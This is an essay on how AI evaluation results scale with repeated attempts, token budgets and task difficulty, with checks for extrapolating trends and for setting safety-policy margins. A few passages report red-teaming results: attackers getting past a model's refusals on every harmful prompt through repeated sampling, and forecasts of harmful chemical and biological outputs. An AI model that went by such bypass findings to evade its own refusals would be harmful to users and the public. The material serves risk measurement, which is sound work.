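Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent.

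1. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p.
2. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k.
3. At least one attempt succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 1% chance of success on each attempt (p = 1%), its chance of succeeding at least once is 10% in 10 attempts, 63% in 100 and 99.996% in 1,000. Each extra attempt multiplies the chance that every attempt fails by 0.99, so that chance falls exponentially.

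The average over a whole benchmark falls more slowly. The model soon solves the easy tasks, and after k attempts most of the remaining failures come from tasks with p below about 1/k. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 1/k of the tasks are that hard. The exact average is

average failure = the integral of (1 − p)^k, from p = 0 to p = 1 = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

For large k this is a power law, and ten times as many attempts leave a tenth as many failures.

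Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved the general rule that the average failure rate after k attempts falls like k^(−b) if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1). An even spread of tasks gives b = 1. A benchmark with more very hard tasks has a smaller b, and at b = 0.5, halving the failures takes four times as many attempts.

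They checked this on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful prompts that a model should refuse. The failure rate on each problem or prompt fell exponentially with more attempts, while the average failure rate usually followed a power law. The exception was Meta's Llama 3 8B. Attackers got past its refusals on every prompt within their budget, so no group of extremely hard prompts slowed the decline, and its average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

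### Ten thousand attempts per problem

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues collected the mathematics data for *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). They gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. Google's small Gemma-2B model solved 0.02% of the competitive programming problems in CodeContests with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real software bugs, a DeepSeek model solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt.

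Brown and colleagues fitted the formula exp(a × k^b), where a and b are negative, to the share of problems solved in k attempts. It fitted most of the curves well, but not those for one set of formal proofs. As k grows, the formula always approaches 100%, whatever data it is fitted to. They point out that this is true in principle, since a model that gives every possible text some probability will eventually write every solution. The same is true of random typing, so it is more useful to ask how many problems a model solves in a number of attempts that somebody could afford. Eight models from the Pythia family solved no CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts each.

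Extra attempts also help only if someone can tell which one succeeded. Unit tests can check a program, but a word problem has no such check. On one set of mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer for 82.9% of the problems in 100 attempts and for 98.44% in 10,000. The accuracy of the best automatic method for choosing a final answer rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains why choosing the most common answer stops helping. With enough attempts, the vote settles on the answer the model is most likely to give, so the chosen answer to each problem is either always right or always wrong.

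### One impossible task in a hundred

If 1% of the tasks in the benchmark with evenly spread p were impossible, average failure would be 0.01 + 0.99 ÷ (k + 1).

| Attempts per task | Failure, all tasks possible | Failure, 1% impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.5% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 1.98% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 1.10% |
| Limit | 0 | 1% |

At ten attempts, the failure rates on the two benchmarks differ by 0.9 percentage points. With 200 tasks, the standard error of each rate is about 2 points, so the evaluator can't tell them apart. Telling them apart would take about 4,000 tasks. By 1,000 attempts, one failure rate is eleven times the other.

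Real benchmarks contain such tasks. Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B-Instruct could not reach 100% on 128 grade-school math problems from GSM8K because the answer key was wrong for one of them.

Even a test with 4,000 tasks would not show whether the hardest 1% are impossible or merely very hard. If the model solved those tasks once in 100,000 attempts, the overall failure rate after ten attempts would be only a ten-thousandth of a percentage point lower than if they were impossible, but after a million attempts it would be close to zero.

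*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proved that the problem is general. Results from n attempts per task determine average success for up to n attempts. Beyond n, they usually narrow it only to a range of values, and that range remains however many tasks the evaluator adds. For example, a benchmark with 33 carefully chosen levels of difficulty gives exactly the same results at 64 attempts as one with evenly spread p, but by 10,000 attempts the first benchmark's failure rate is more than 10,000 times lower.

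They measured this range on the data from Brown and colleagues. Even knowing the results of 16 attempts per task perfectly left the failure rate at 1,000 attempts uncertain by a factor of between 1.5 and more than 2,600, depending on the model and benchmark. With 64 attempts, the range for the mathematics problems shrank to about 3%. On CodeContests, Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed all 10,000 attempts on 87 of the 140 problems, and the data don't show how many of those it would ever solve.

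Forecasters get a single prediction by assuming a shape for the distribution of p. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain why extending a straight line on logarithmic axes predicts poorly. The failure rate may be the sum of a large term that shrinks quickly and a small term that shrinks slowly, and only the large one shows up in a small number of attempts. Impossible tasks are the extreme case, a term that never shrinks. The paper instead assumes that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fits it to the number of successes on each task. With 10,000 attempts in total, this method predicted the results of 10,000 attempts per problem much better than earlier methods.

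A beta distribution gives no weight to impossible tasks, so the failure rate it forecasts always approaches zero as attempts increase. It can also miss a single hard task. In the GSM8K data that Singh and Singh used, Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved one problem in only 13 of 10,000 attempts and every other problem more than 20% of the time. The beta forecast understated the remaining failure rate in that data by a factor of at least 85.

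Averages hide persistent failures in other settings too. In *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on questions about images, varying model size and image resolution. On questions that required perception more than reasoning, 72% of the fitted curves had an error floor of practically zero. Yet in 26.5% of cases, one series of models got the same perception question mostly wrong at every size and resolution.

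### Forecasting rare behaviour

The formula for repeated attempts also applies to harm. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one query in a million, a test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem, while a million queries from users have a 63% chance of producing at least one dangerous answer.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extracted more information from each test query. A query that never produced a harmful answer may still have a small probability of doing so, and for a specific harmful sentence they could calculate that probability directly from the model. Their forecast then takes four steps:

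1. Calculate the probability p of the harmful output for each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n and convert the score back to a probability. The result is the forecast for the worst of n queries.

A straight line on these axes means −ln p for the worst query shrinks as a power of n. Suppose the line gives p = 10^(−8) for the worst of 100 queries and 10^(−6) for the worst of 1,000. The magnitude of the exponent shrinks by a quarter with each tenfold increase in n, so the forecast is 10^(−4.5), or 0.003%, for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 0.04% for the worst of 100,000.

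Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for as many as 90,000. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

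The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Forecasts of how often a query's probability would exceed a threshold were more accurate, with average errors of about 0.8 powers of ten.

The method assumes that the highest scores follow the tail of a Gumbel distribution, one of three shapes that extreme values can take under fairly general conditions. It also assumes that the ten highest test scores already lie in that tail, and that users will send the same kinds of query as the testers did. Adversaries who adapt to the model violate this last assumption. Jones and colleagues forecast to at most a thousand times as many queries as they tested, because checking forecasts beyond that costs too much, but companies' models answer billions of queries a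 day.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives a formula for a case in which the line fits well but misses the danger entirely. Suppose a fraction ε of queries belongs to a rare type that behaves differently. The probability that m test queries include none of that type while N later queries include at least one is about

e^(−mε) × (1 − e^(−Nε))

If a rare type makes up one query in 10,000, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 90% chance of missing it, while 100,000 later queries will almost certainly include it. If the test does miss it, the ten highest test scores all come from ordinary queries.

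*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts with a related method. But its test used 30% of 7,725 queries to predict the other 70%, so it extrapolated only slightly more than twofold.

### Larger token budgets

A model can also spend more effort within one attempt. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the token limits on seven benchmarks (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). They let models summarize earlier work when their context window filled up and submit up to 999 answers per attempt. The table covers five of the benchmarks and averages over six models. Its last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in the token budget.

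| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
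| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The measured gain on TerminalBench is small only because the new limit is barely higher than the old one. All six models were still improving when they reached it. On HealthBench, all six levelled off within the usual limit. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the test had only 12 problems.

On the two cybersecurity benchmarks, most models were still improving at 50 or 100 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that models solved about 8% of its tasks only after using between 10 and 50 million tokens. Older models had levelled off much earlier, so evaluators had concluded that a larger budget would hardly change the results. A run with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, so the expense comes mainly from repeating many tasks.

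A fixed token budget shortens measured time horizons too. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models' 80% time horizon on cybersecurity tasks was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The number of tokens an AI agent needs for a task grows almost in proportion to the time a person needs, from thousands for a one-minute task to billions for a week's work, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so the limit understates their abilities the most and makes progress look slower than it is. Over the past year of releases, the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

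Without the 2.5-million cap, models succeeded so often on AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

In AISI's cybersecurity tests, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points to the success rate. This can't continue past 100%, and in other tests the gains shrank well before then. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared solutions produced with 100,000 to 100 million tokens, using Elo ratings, which rank chess players by their results against each other. Taking the best of many independent attempts gains 400 points for each tenfold increase in attempts, because the best of ten times as many attempts wins with odds of ten to one. The agents improved across the whole range, but gained less from each tenfold increase in tokens at larger budgets. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) likewise found that the performance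 of ten leading models plateaued in longer runs.

### Spending until a person is cheaper

In July 2026 METR proposed measuring an AI agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. Calculating the horizon requires a curve of improvement against spending for both the agent and the human.

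METR applied it to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as quickly as possible. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that each 1% speed-up takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. Six AI models started from a record set in March 2026 and spent up to $10,000 per run, mostly on experiments. Their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found little and then levelled off, while newer models kept improving roughly in proportion to the logarithm of spending.

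Part of the apparent progress was noise. Training times vary from run to run, so the best score so far improves with repeated tries even if nothing has changed. When METR retested the solutions from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, the gains disappeared.

The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work.

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
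| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Raising the assumed cost tenfold multiplies the horizon of Opus 4.8 by 120. Most of that increase comes from the step between $1,000 and $2,500, which multiplies the horizon by 27. The crossing points imply that Opus 4.8 had gained about 0.12% after spending $120 and 1.3% after $3,300. Between those points its curve stays close to the human line, so a modest change in the line's slope moves the crossing point a long way. At higher spending the curve is nearly flat, and the horizon grows only roughly in proportion to the assumed cost. The $14,400 figure is also beyond the $10,000 limit on each run. If agents improve until their curve no longer falls below the human one, there will be no crossing point and the measure will be undefined.

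### Larger puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time. A stack of N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy was almost perfect with 5 disks and near zero with 8 or more. Other models and puzzles showed similar collapses, and beyond a certain size the models also wrote less reasoning. From these results, the paper suggested that current methods "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

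Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blames the design of the test. The models had to write out every move, at about 10 tokens each, within a limit of 64,000 tokens, which leaves room for 12 or 13 disks at most. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came at fewer disks, and argues that the models chose to cut long answers short. When asked for a program that prints the moves, several models solved the 15-disk puzzle with high accuracy, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. In a river-crossing puzzle, the versions with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three have no solution, but the test marked the models as failing them. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism.

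The objection about the river puzzle is decisive for those versions. The objection about output length is only partly convincing, since writing a famous program is easier than carrying out its steps. The score could also collapse without any change in ability, because every move must be correct. A model that gets each move right 99.5% of the time would complete the tower 86% of the time with 5 disks, 28% with 8 and 0.6% with 10. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves with 10 disks and failed within 50 with 12, which a constant error rate doesn't readily explain. Giving the models the solution method did not help.

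Shojaee and colleagues had good evidence that these models could not reliably write out long solutions in a single answer, but much less evidence about what the models could do with more attempts. They took 25 samples per puzzle size, and 25 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 11%. At that rate, a model would solve the puzzle within ten attempts about 70% of the time.

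## How to check an extrapolation and what to report

An evaluator can run seven checks before extending a curve to later dates, larger models, longer tasks or more attempts. Most reuse measurements the evaluator already has. Any of them can expose a bad extrapolation, but a curve that passes all seven can still be wrong.

### 1. Hold out the top of the range

Evaluators often test a curve on randomly chosen points left out of the fit. Such points usually lie between points the curve was fitted to, so this tests interpolation. To test extrapolation, the evaluator sorts the measurements by the input that the forecast will extend, fits the curve to the lower half or two-thirds, and predicts the rest. For comparison, the evaluator should also predict those points with a crude method that fits nothing. It is a warning sign if the curve predicts better than the crude method inside the fitted range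 but worse above it.

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, found this pattern in methods for shortening benchmarks, which are used because testing a model on every question is expensive. These methods use other models' past results to choose a small set of questions and to build a formula that estimates a new model's full score from its answers. A crude alternative is to average the results on randomly chosen questions. The table gives typical errors in points, using 30 past models and a tenth of the questions.

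| Method | Past models from the whole range | New model from an unseen family | Past models from the weaker half, new models from the top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR++ | 1.93 | 1.92 | 11.36 |
| gp-IRT | 2.35 | 2.61 | 4.28 |
| AIPW | 3.02 | 3.06 | 3.57 |
| Random questions | 3.54 | 3.34 | 3.82 |

Six of the seven methods did better than choosing questions at random within the tested range. On the strongest models, only AIPW did, and its lead was small enough to be due to chance. AIPW takes a random sample of questions and corrects the estimate using the other models' results. The best method within the range, mRMR++, favours questions that were moderately difficult for past models, and a much stronger model may get all of those right. Holding out a whole family of models did not reveal the problem, because the held-out models were no stronger than the rest.

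*Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) found that every method relying on past results did worse than random sampling when those results came from older models and the methods were tested on newer ones. Such methods don't always fail, though. The compressed benchmarks in *Zipbench* (2026), built from the weakest three-quarters of models, had an average error of 3.2 points on the strongest quarter, close to the 3.0 points for the opposite direction. That comparison includes five rival methods but not random sampling.

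The same check can be used to choose how many parameters a formula should have. Designers of fusion reactors need to predict confinement time, a measure of how long the hot fuel keeps its energy, for machines larger than any that exist. In *Revisiting confinement scalings and fusion performance with a perspective optimized for extrapolation*, Butt, Verdoolaege and colleagues (2026) compared power laws with one to nine variables, such as electric current and machine size. Going from three variables to nine raised R² only from 0.935 to 0.957. They then fitted each formula to the lowest 30% to 60% of confinement times and scored it on those between the 85th and 95th percentiles. Formulas with one or two variables did badly, and the one with three did about as well as the one with nine.

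Measurements from one machine could fall on both sides of that split, so Butt and colleagues also ordered the machines by age and predicted each from the older ones. The typical error was lowest with three variables and rose when they added more. When they ordered the machines in other ways, three to five variables worked best.

This test was still easier than a real forecast because Butt and colleagues had chosen the variables using the whole database, including the machines they later predicted. Held-out data also loses its value when an analyst tries several curves on it and keeps the one that fits best.

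Holding out the largest runs also tests a curve only as far as those runs extend. Legendre could have held out his largest tables and still missed the error in his formula, because they barely extended the range of the logarithm it depends on. A scaling law that predicts well at ten times the compute of its largest fitted run has not been tested at 2,400 times. Predicting well along one variable also doesn't ensure predicting well along another. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) used results from prompts with up to two worked examples to predict scores with three, and reached an R² above 0.9, but predicting the scores of larger models remained hard.

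### 2. Refit as the range grows

The evaluator fits the curve to the lowest part of the range, then adds measurements a few at a time, refitting and recording each parameter at every step. A parameter that keeps moving in one direction has not reached its long-run value. Gauss noticed this drift in Legendre's constant, and METR's estimated doubling time has fallen from about seven months to under four.

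Successive fits share most of their data, so a few unlucky measurements can make the fits appear to drift steadily. Fitting separate stretches of the range or collecting more data avoids this. Osei (2026) encountered such a false drift in *Fairness Under Prediction Error in Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines*, which simulates a program that divides a budget between two groups of people. The program has to give both groups the same predicted benefit per person, but prediction errors make the true benefits differ.

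With 20 simulations per setting, the true gap between the groups shrank from 0.0204 to 0.0154 as the population grew from 2,000 to 8,000 people, as if it would vanish in a large enough population. With 100 simulations per setting, the gap stayed between 0.0152 and 0.0159 for populations from 1,000 to 8,000 people.

A stable fitted parameter is only weak evidence that an extrapolation is right. Von Foerster's formula for world population, fitted in several different centuries, would have predicted an infinite population at roughly the same date each time. Legendre's constant also barely changed over his tables, because they ended where the true value was passing through a flat peak.

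### 3. Look for a pattern in the residuals

The evaluator plots the residuals in order of the input, on a scale where measurement errors are about equally large everywhere. For time horizons, that scale is logarithmic. Residuals that come only from noise should switch sign irregularly. A run of residuals with the same sign at the top of the range is the most important warning, because the forecast starts there.

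Take again the quantity that nearly doubles every year towards a ceiling of 1,000, with an exponential fitted to years 0 to 7. The residuals, as percentages of the fitted value, are:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | −1.9 | −0.7 | +0.4 | +1.3 | +1.9 | +1.8 | +0.5 | −3.4 |

The exponential is too high at both ends and too low in the middle, which is the pattern a bend produces. The bend can't be seen from R², which is 0.9999 on the logarithmic scale.

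With so few points, the pattern in the residuals would be weak evidence even if the evaluator could see it. Three negative and five positive residuals in random order would form groups this tidy one time in seven. Ordinary noise of 10% would also hide the pattern. A curve with enough parameters can fit a trend that a simpler one would leave in the residuals, so a residual plot with no pattern is weaker evidence for a flexible curve than for a straight line.

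### 4. See whether the bend lies inside the tested range

A curve that levels off has a parameter that sets where it bends. For a logistic curve, this is the halfway point. For the formula c × (1 − e^(−x/τ)), it is the scale τ, because the curve reaches 63% of its ceiling c at x = τ. If the fitted value of this parameter lies above every tested input, the evaluator has extrapolated the bend.

Osei met this problem when studying how the gap between the groups grows with the size of the prediction errors. Osei fitted five forms to the first experiment, which covered errors from 0 to 3. A square-root curve fitted ten times worse than the others. The power law had an exponent of 0.97, so it was almost a straight line. Two levelling-off curves fitted better than either, but their bends lay far outside the data, with a scale τ of 8.3 for one and a corresponding value of about 16 for the other.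 Osei concluded that real saturation could not yet be distinguished from a slow bend using these data.

Osei then extended the range to 20. The straight line now fitted 30 times worse than the best curve, whose fitted scale τ fell to 3.95. Fitting all the data together gave a τ of 3.90, with a margin of 0.37, and a ceiling of 0.155.

So the first experiment had suggested the right form, but with a scale twice as large as it should have been. A curve with a scale of 8.3 that matches the final curve at an error of 3 would level off at about 0.27, which is 77% too high. Yet at an error of 3, the real gap had already reached 54% of its ceiling.

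A curve's turning point has to fall inside the range of the data, but that isn't enough to make an extrapolation reliable. Ge and colleagues' logistic curve for METR's horizons and Pearl, Reed and Kish's 1940 curve for the US population both met this condition, and both extrapolations failed.

In both cases the measurements were well below the fitted ceiling. GPT-5's horizon was about 63% of Ge's ceiling, and the 1940 census count was 71% of Pearl's. Osei's largest errors came from extending the fitted curve to 99%. An evaluator could reasonably require measurements to reach 90% of a fitted ceiling before reporting it as measured. Even when scores level off, the cause may be faulty questions, as on MMLU.

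### 5. Fit rival forms and report the spread

The evaluator fits several plausible functional forms to the same data, measuring errors on the same scale, and compares their predictions at the point of the forecast. The choice of form matters only if those predictions differ, in which case the published result should include the differences.

Butt and colleagues did this for SPARC, an experimental fusion machine under construction. The table shows four formulas for its confinement time and the current SPARC would need to reach its design performance.

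| Formula | Confinement time (seconds) | Current needed (million amperes) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual design formula | 0.77 | 8.7 |
| Three variables | 0.68 | 9.6 |
| Four variables | 0.58 | 11.1 |
| Fitted only to metal-walled machines | 0.52 | 11.2 |

The formulas with three and four variables both include a correction for metal walls, and their R² values are 0.939 and 0.946. Despite this small difference in fit, their predicted confinement times differ by 15%. The choice of formula also determines whether the machine is expected to reach its target safely, because at 11.1 million amperes and the strongest available magnetic field the plasma would approach a dangerous instability.

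AI forecasts can vary widely with the choice of curve and its parameters. Four curves fitted METR's results almost equally well, but one of them almost never reaches month-long tasks. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa pointed to one parameter in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, how much easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. Plausible values put the arrival of an AI that replaces human programmers anywhere from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data on which value is right.

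The spread covers only the forms the analysts fitted, so it is a minimum estimate of the uncertainty. For example, all four fusion formulas are power laws, so they would all miss any departure from that form. Analysts can also widen or narrow the spread by choosing which forms to include. A fair rule is to list the forms before seeing the forecasts, and to drop one only when it fails a held-out test or breaks a known limit.

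### 6. Simulate data from a rival form

When one form fits slightly better than another, the evaluator needs to know whether the comparison could have detected the difference:

1. Fit the rival form to the real measurements.
2. Generate artificial data from it, with the same inputs and the same amount of noise.
3. Fit both forms to the artificial data and note which one fits better.
4. Repeat this a thousand times and count how often the form that produced the data wins.

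A count near half means the comparison does no better than chance. The evaluator should repeat the exercise with data generated from the favoured form, since some comparisons tend to pick the same form whichever one generated the data.

In the example with a ceiling of 1,000, one can approximate the answer without a simulation. The noise is 10%, the true curve is logistic, and the only alternative is an exponential.

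| Data | Measurements | Comparison picks the logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| Years 0 to 7, one a year | 8 | 60% |
| Years 0 to 7, sixteen a year | 128 | 84% |
| Years 0 to 10, one a year | 11 | 97% |

Three more years of single measurements help more than repeating every earlier measurement sixteen times, because the two curves separate quickly once the quantity nears half its ceiling. An evaluator can therefore use a simulation to decide what data to collect next, which is often data over a longer range.

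Sometimes no amount of data within the range would help, as Singh and Singh proved for repeated attempts. The simulation also depends on its assumptions about noise. If errors are shared across measurements, as when one faulty set of tasks affects every model, the simulation will make the comparison look more reliable than it is.

### 7. Impose known limits and mechanisms

The evaluator lists the constraints that must hold regardless of the data and rejects any functional form that violates one. In Osei's simulation, each person's share lies between 0 and 1 and the budget is fixed, so the gap between the groups cannot grow forever. That rules out the straight line and the power law before anyone runs an experiment. Chebyshev's proof about the primes ruled out Legendre's constant in the same way.

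A limit can be true but too loose to help. Osei derived a ceiling for the gap that holds for errors of any size, but it is well above the level where the measured gap flattens out. The nine-month limit on how fast a population can double was similarly little help in testing von Foerster's formula.

Models can keep improving at harder work after they reach the limit of a test's score, so that limit should not be mistaken for a limit on ability. A mechanism proposed to explain a curve needs to be tested against other data, such as birth rates for a population curve.

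### Changes that begin beyond the data

For any curve that passes every check, another curve can match it up to the last measurement and then turn sharply. The checks use only the measurements and the known limits, so they give the same result for both curves unless a known limit rules one out.

This argument also applies to holding out the top of the range. A successful test shows that the lower part of the data predicted the upper part, but the forecaster must still assume that the pattern continues beyond the data. For example, the Spanish epidemic data that Castro and colleagues used could not show the effect of the business closures that followed.

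A forecaster who knows why a quantity is growing can check an extrapolation by watching the causes, which may change before the total does. A forecaster can also take a few measurements beyond the fitted range. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, predictions for larger models improved greatly when the researchers added a tenth of those models' results to the fit. An evaluator who can do only a few runs at the next scale should therefore do them before publishing a long-range forecast.

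### What a forecast should state

A published extrapolation should give the tested range, the functional form and the forecast horizon, meaning the date or input beyond which the evaluator makes no claim. A sensible forecast horizon is no further out than the longest held-out prediction the same method has got right. The four-month doubling time predicted METR's time horizons fairly well for 15 months after GPT-5, or about four doublings. That one success gives some support to a similar forecast up to early 2028 and almost none to a forecast for 2035.

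When a test is saturated, an evaluator should report a bound instead of a point estimate. If a model solves all 20 of the hardest tasks, its success rate on such tasks is at least 86% with 95% confidence, because a model with a lower rate would solve all 20 less than 5% of the time. The result sets no upper limit on what the model can do with longer tasks.

A point estimate alone doesn't show how uncertain a measurement is. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Reporting "between 2 and 20 hours" would be less exciting but more accurate than reporting the single figure. Kwa wrote that the true value might be 3.5 hours or 6.5, and that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

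For safety decisions, whether a test gives an upper or a lower bound on a model's ability matters more than the size of the bound. A developer who says that a model is not yet dangerous needs an upper bound, but a saturated test gives only a lower one, so its result should count as a failure to rule out the danger.

### Dated forecasts and harder tasks

Evaluators can learn how far to trust their extrapolations only if they record them with dates and ranges and later compare them with the results. Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 forecast was easy to score because it gave a median, a 20th percentile and an 80th percentile for the end of the year.

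The simplest score for a series of forecasts is coverage, the share of intervals that contain the actual result. About eight in ten 80% intervals should contain it. If only five in ten do, the forecaster is probably overconfident, since a well-calibrated one would do that badly only about 3% of the time. For quantities that grow exponentially, it also helps to record the error in doublings. METR's seven-month line, for example, ended up about two doublings too low. Forecasts that share an error, such as several dates read from one trend line, should not count as separate successes or failures.

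Evaluators need to have harder tasks ready before models saturate the old ones. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) predicted models' success from ratings of what each question demands. Its predictions worsened on unseen benchmarks, mainly for reasoning models, partly because there were too few extremely difficult questions. Even at the fifth level of difficulty, where questions were scarce, the best models' success rates were well above zero.

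According to Kwa, benchmark designers mostly write tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage in one or two years. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it will double three to six times in that period. From a current horizon of 40 hours, the new tasks would have to take people 320 to 2,560 hours, or about two to fifteen working months. At METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour, a single human attempt would cost $16,000 to $128,000.

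Full human attempts at long tasks are expensive, so evaluators have reason to start early and to look for ways to judge long work without them. They should also run several models on both the old and the new tasks. Otherwise a change of tasks can look like progress, as it would on a chart that mixed GPT-5's time horizons from METR's old and new task suites.

### Forecasts and margins in safety rules

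Some rules already require AI companies to extrapolate. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers developers of the most advanced models. The Code is voluntary, and companies may comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026.

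Companies that sign the chapter sort their models into risk tiers, defined by what the models can do, and must name at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must also:

- estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached, as a range of dates or a probability distribution if they wish, and state the assumptions and uncertainties;
- use their best efforts to collect information relevant to those estimates after a model's release;
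- apply a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable;
- describe the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for going ahead would no longer hold.

The margin has to allow for improvements in capability after the test, for tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability, for safeguards that stop working, and for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". This last requirement comes close to making companies score their forecasts, but a company that kept no dated forecasts has no accuracy to report. The chapter lets each company choose its forecasting method and the size of its margin, provided the margin is appropriate for the risk. A company could therefore comply by extending a single straight line and listing its assumptions.

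The experts who led the drafting recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years. If horizons doubled every four months, they would grow 64-fold between those reviews. The experts also urged the Commission to set up a foresight unit, because nobody at its AI Office was responsible for tracking the newest developments and working out what they meant for the office.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies, most of which define thresholds of dangerous capability and compare test results with them. To help companies follow the EU Code, METR (2025) published a sample framework with a section on estimated timelines to higher tiers.

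Google DeepMind links its safety margins to capability growth most clearly. Version 2.0 of its framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards, and sets an alert threshold below each one. A model that crosses the alert threshold might reach the critical level before the next test. Google DeepMind said it might test more often or move the threshold if progress made this safety buffer too small. Google DeepMind (2025) later said that it still applies safeguards before models reach critical levels, and in April 2026 it added another set of levels to track in some areas.

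A rough calculation shows how large such a buffer must be. Suppose a developer tests every three months and needs a year to build a safeguard. If a model falls just short of the alert threshold in one test, the developer would start work at the next test and finish 15 months after the first. If capability doubles every four months, it would grow about 13-fold in that time, so the alert threshold would have to be about a thirteenth of the dangerous level. If it doubles every seven months, the threshold could be a little under a quarter of that level. Mistaking one growth rate for the other would therefore change the margin by a factor of about three, before any allowance for errors in the test itself.

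Anthropic's policy originally tied each capability level to required safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company committed to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic dropped this unilateral commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a safety roadmap, risk reports and external review. It is therefore important that the risk reports state tested ranges and past forecast errors clearly enough for a reviewer to challenge them.

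### False alarms and missed thresholds

How much evidence should trigger a safeguard depends on what each mistake costs. Let F be the cost of acting when the danger never arrives, M the cost of failing to act when it does, and p the probability that it will arrive. Acting is the cheaper choice on average when

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If missing a threshold would be 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act whenever the probability of crossing it is above about 5%. Under this rule, plausible forecasts of fast progress matter more than the most likely forecast.

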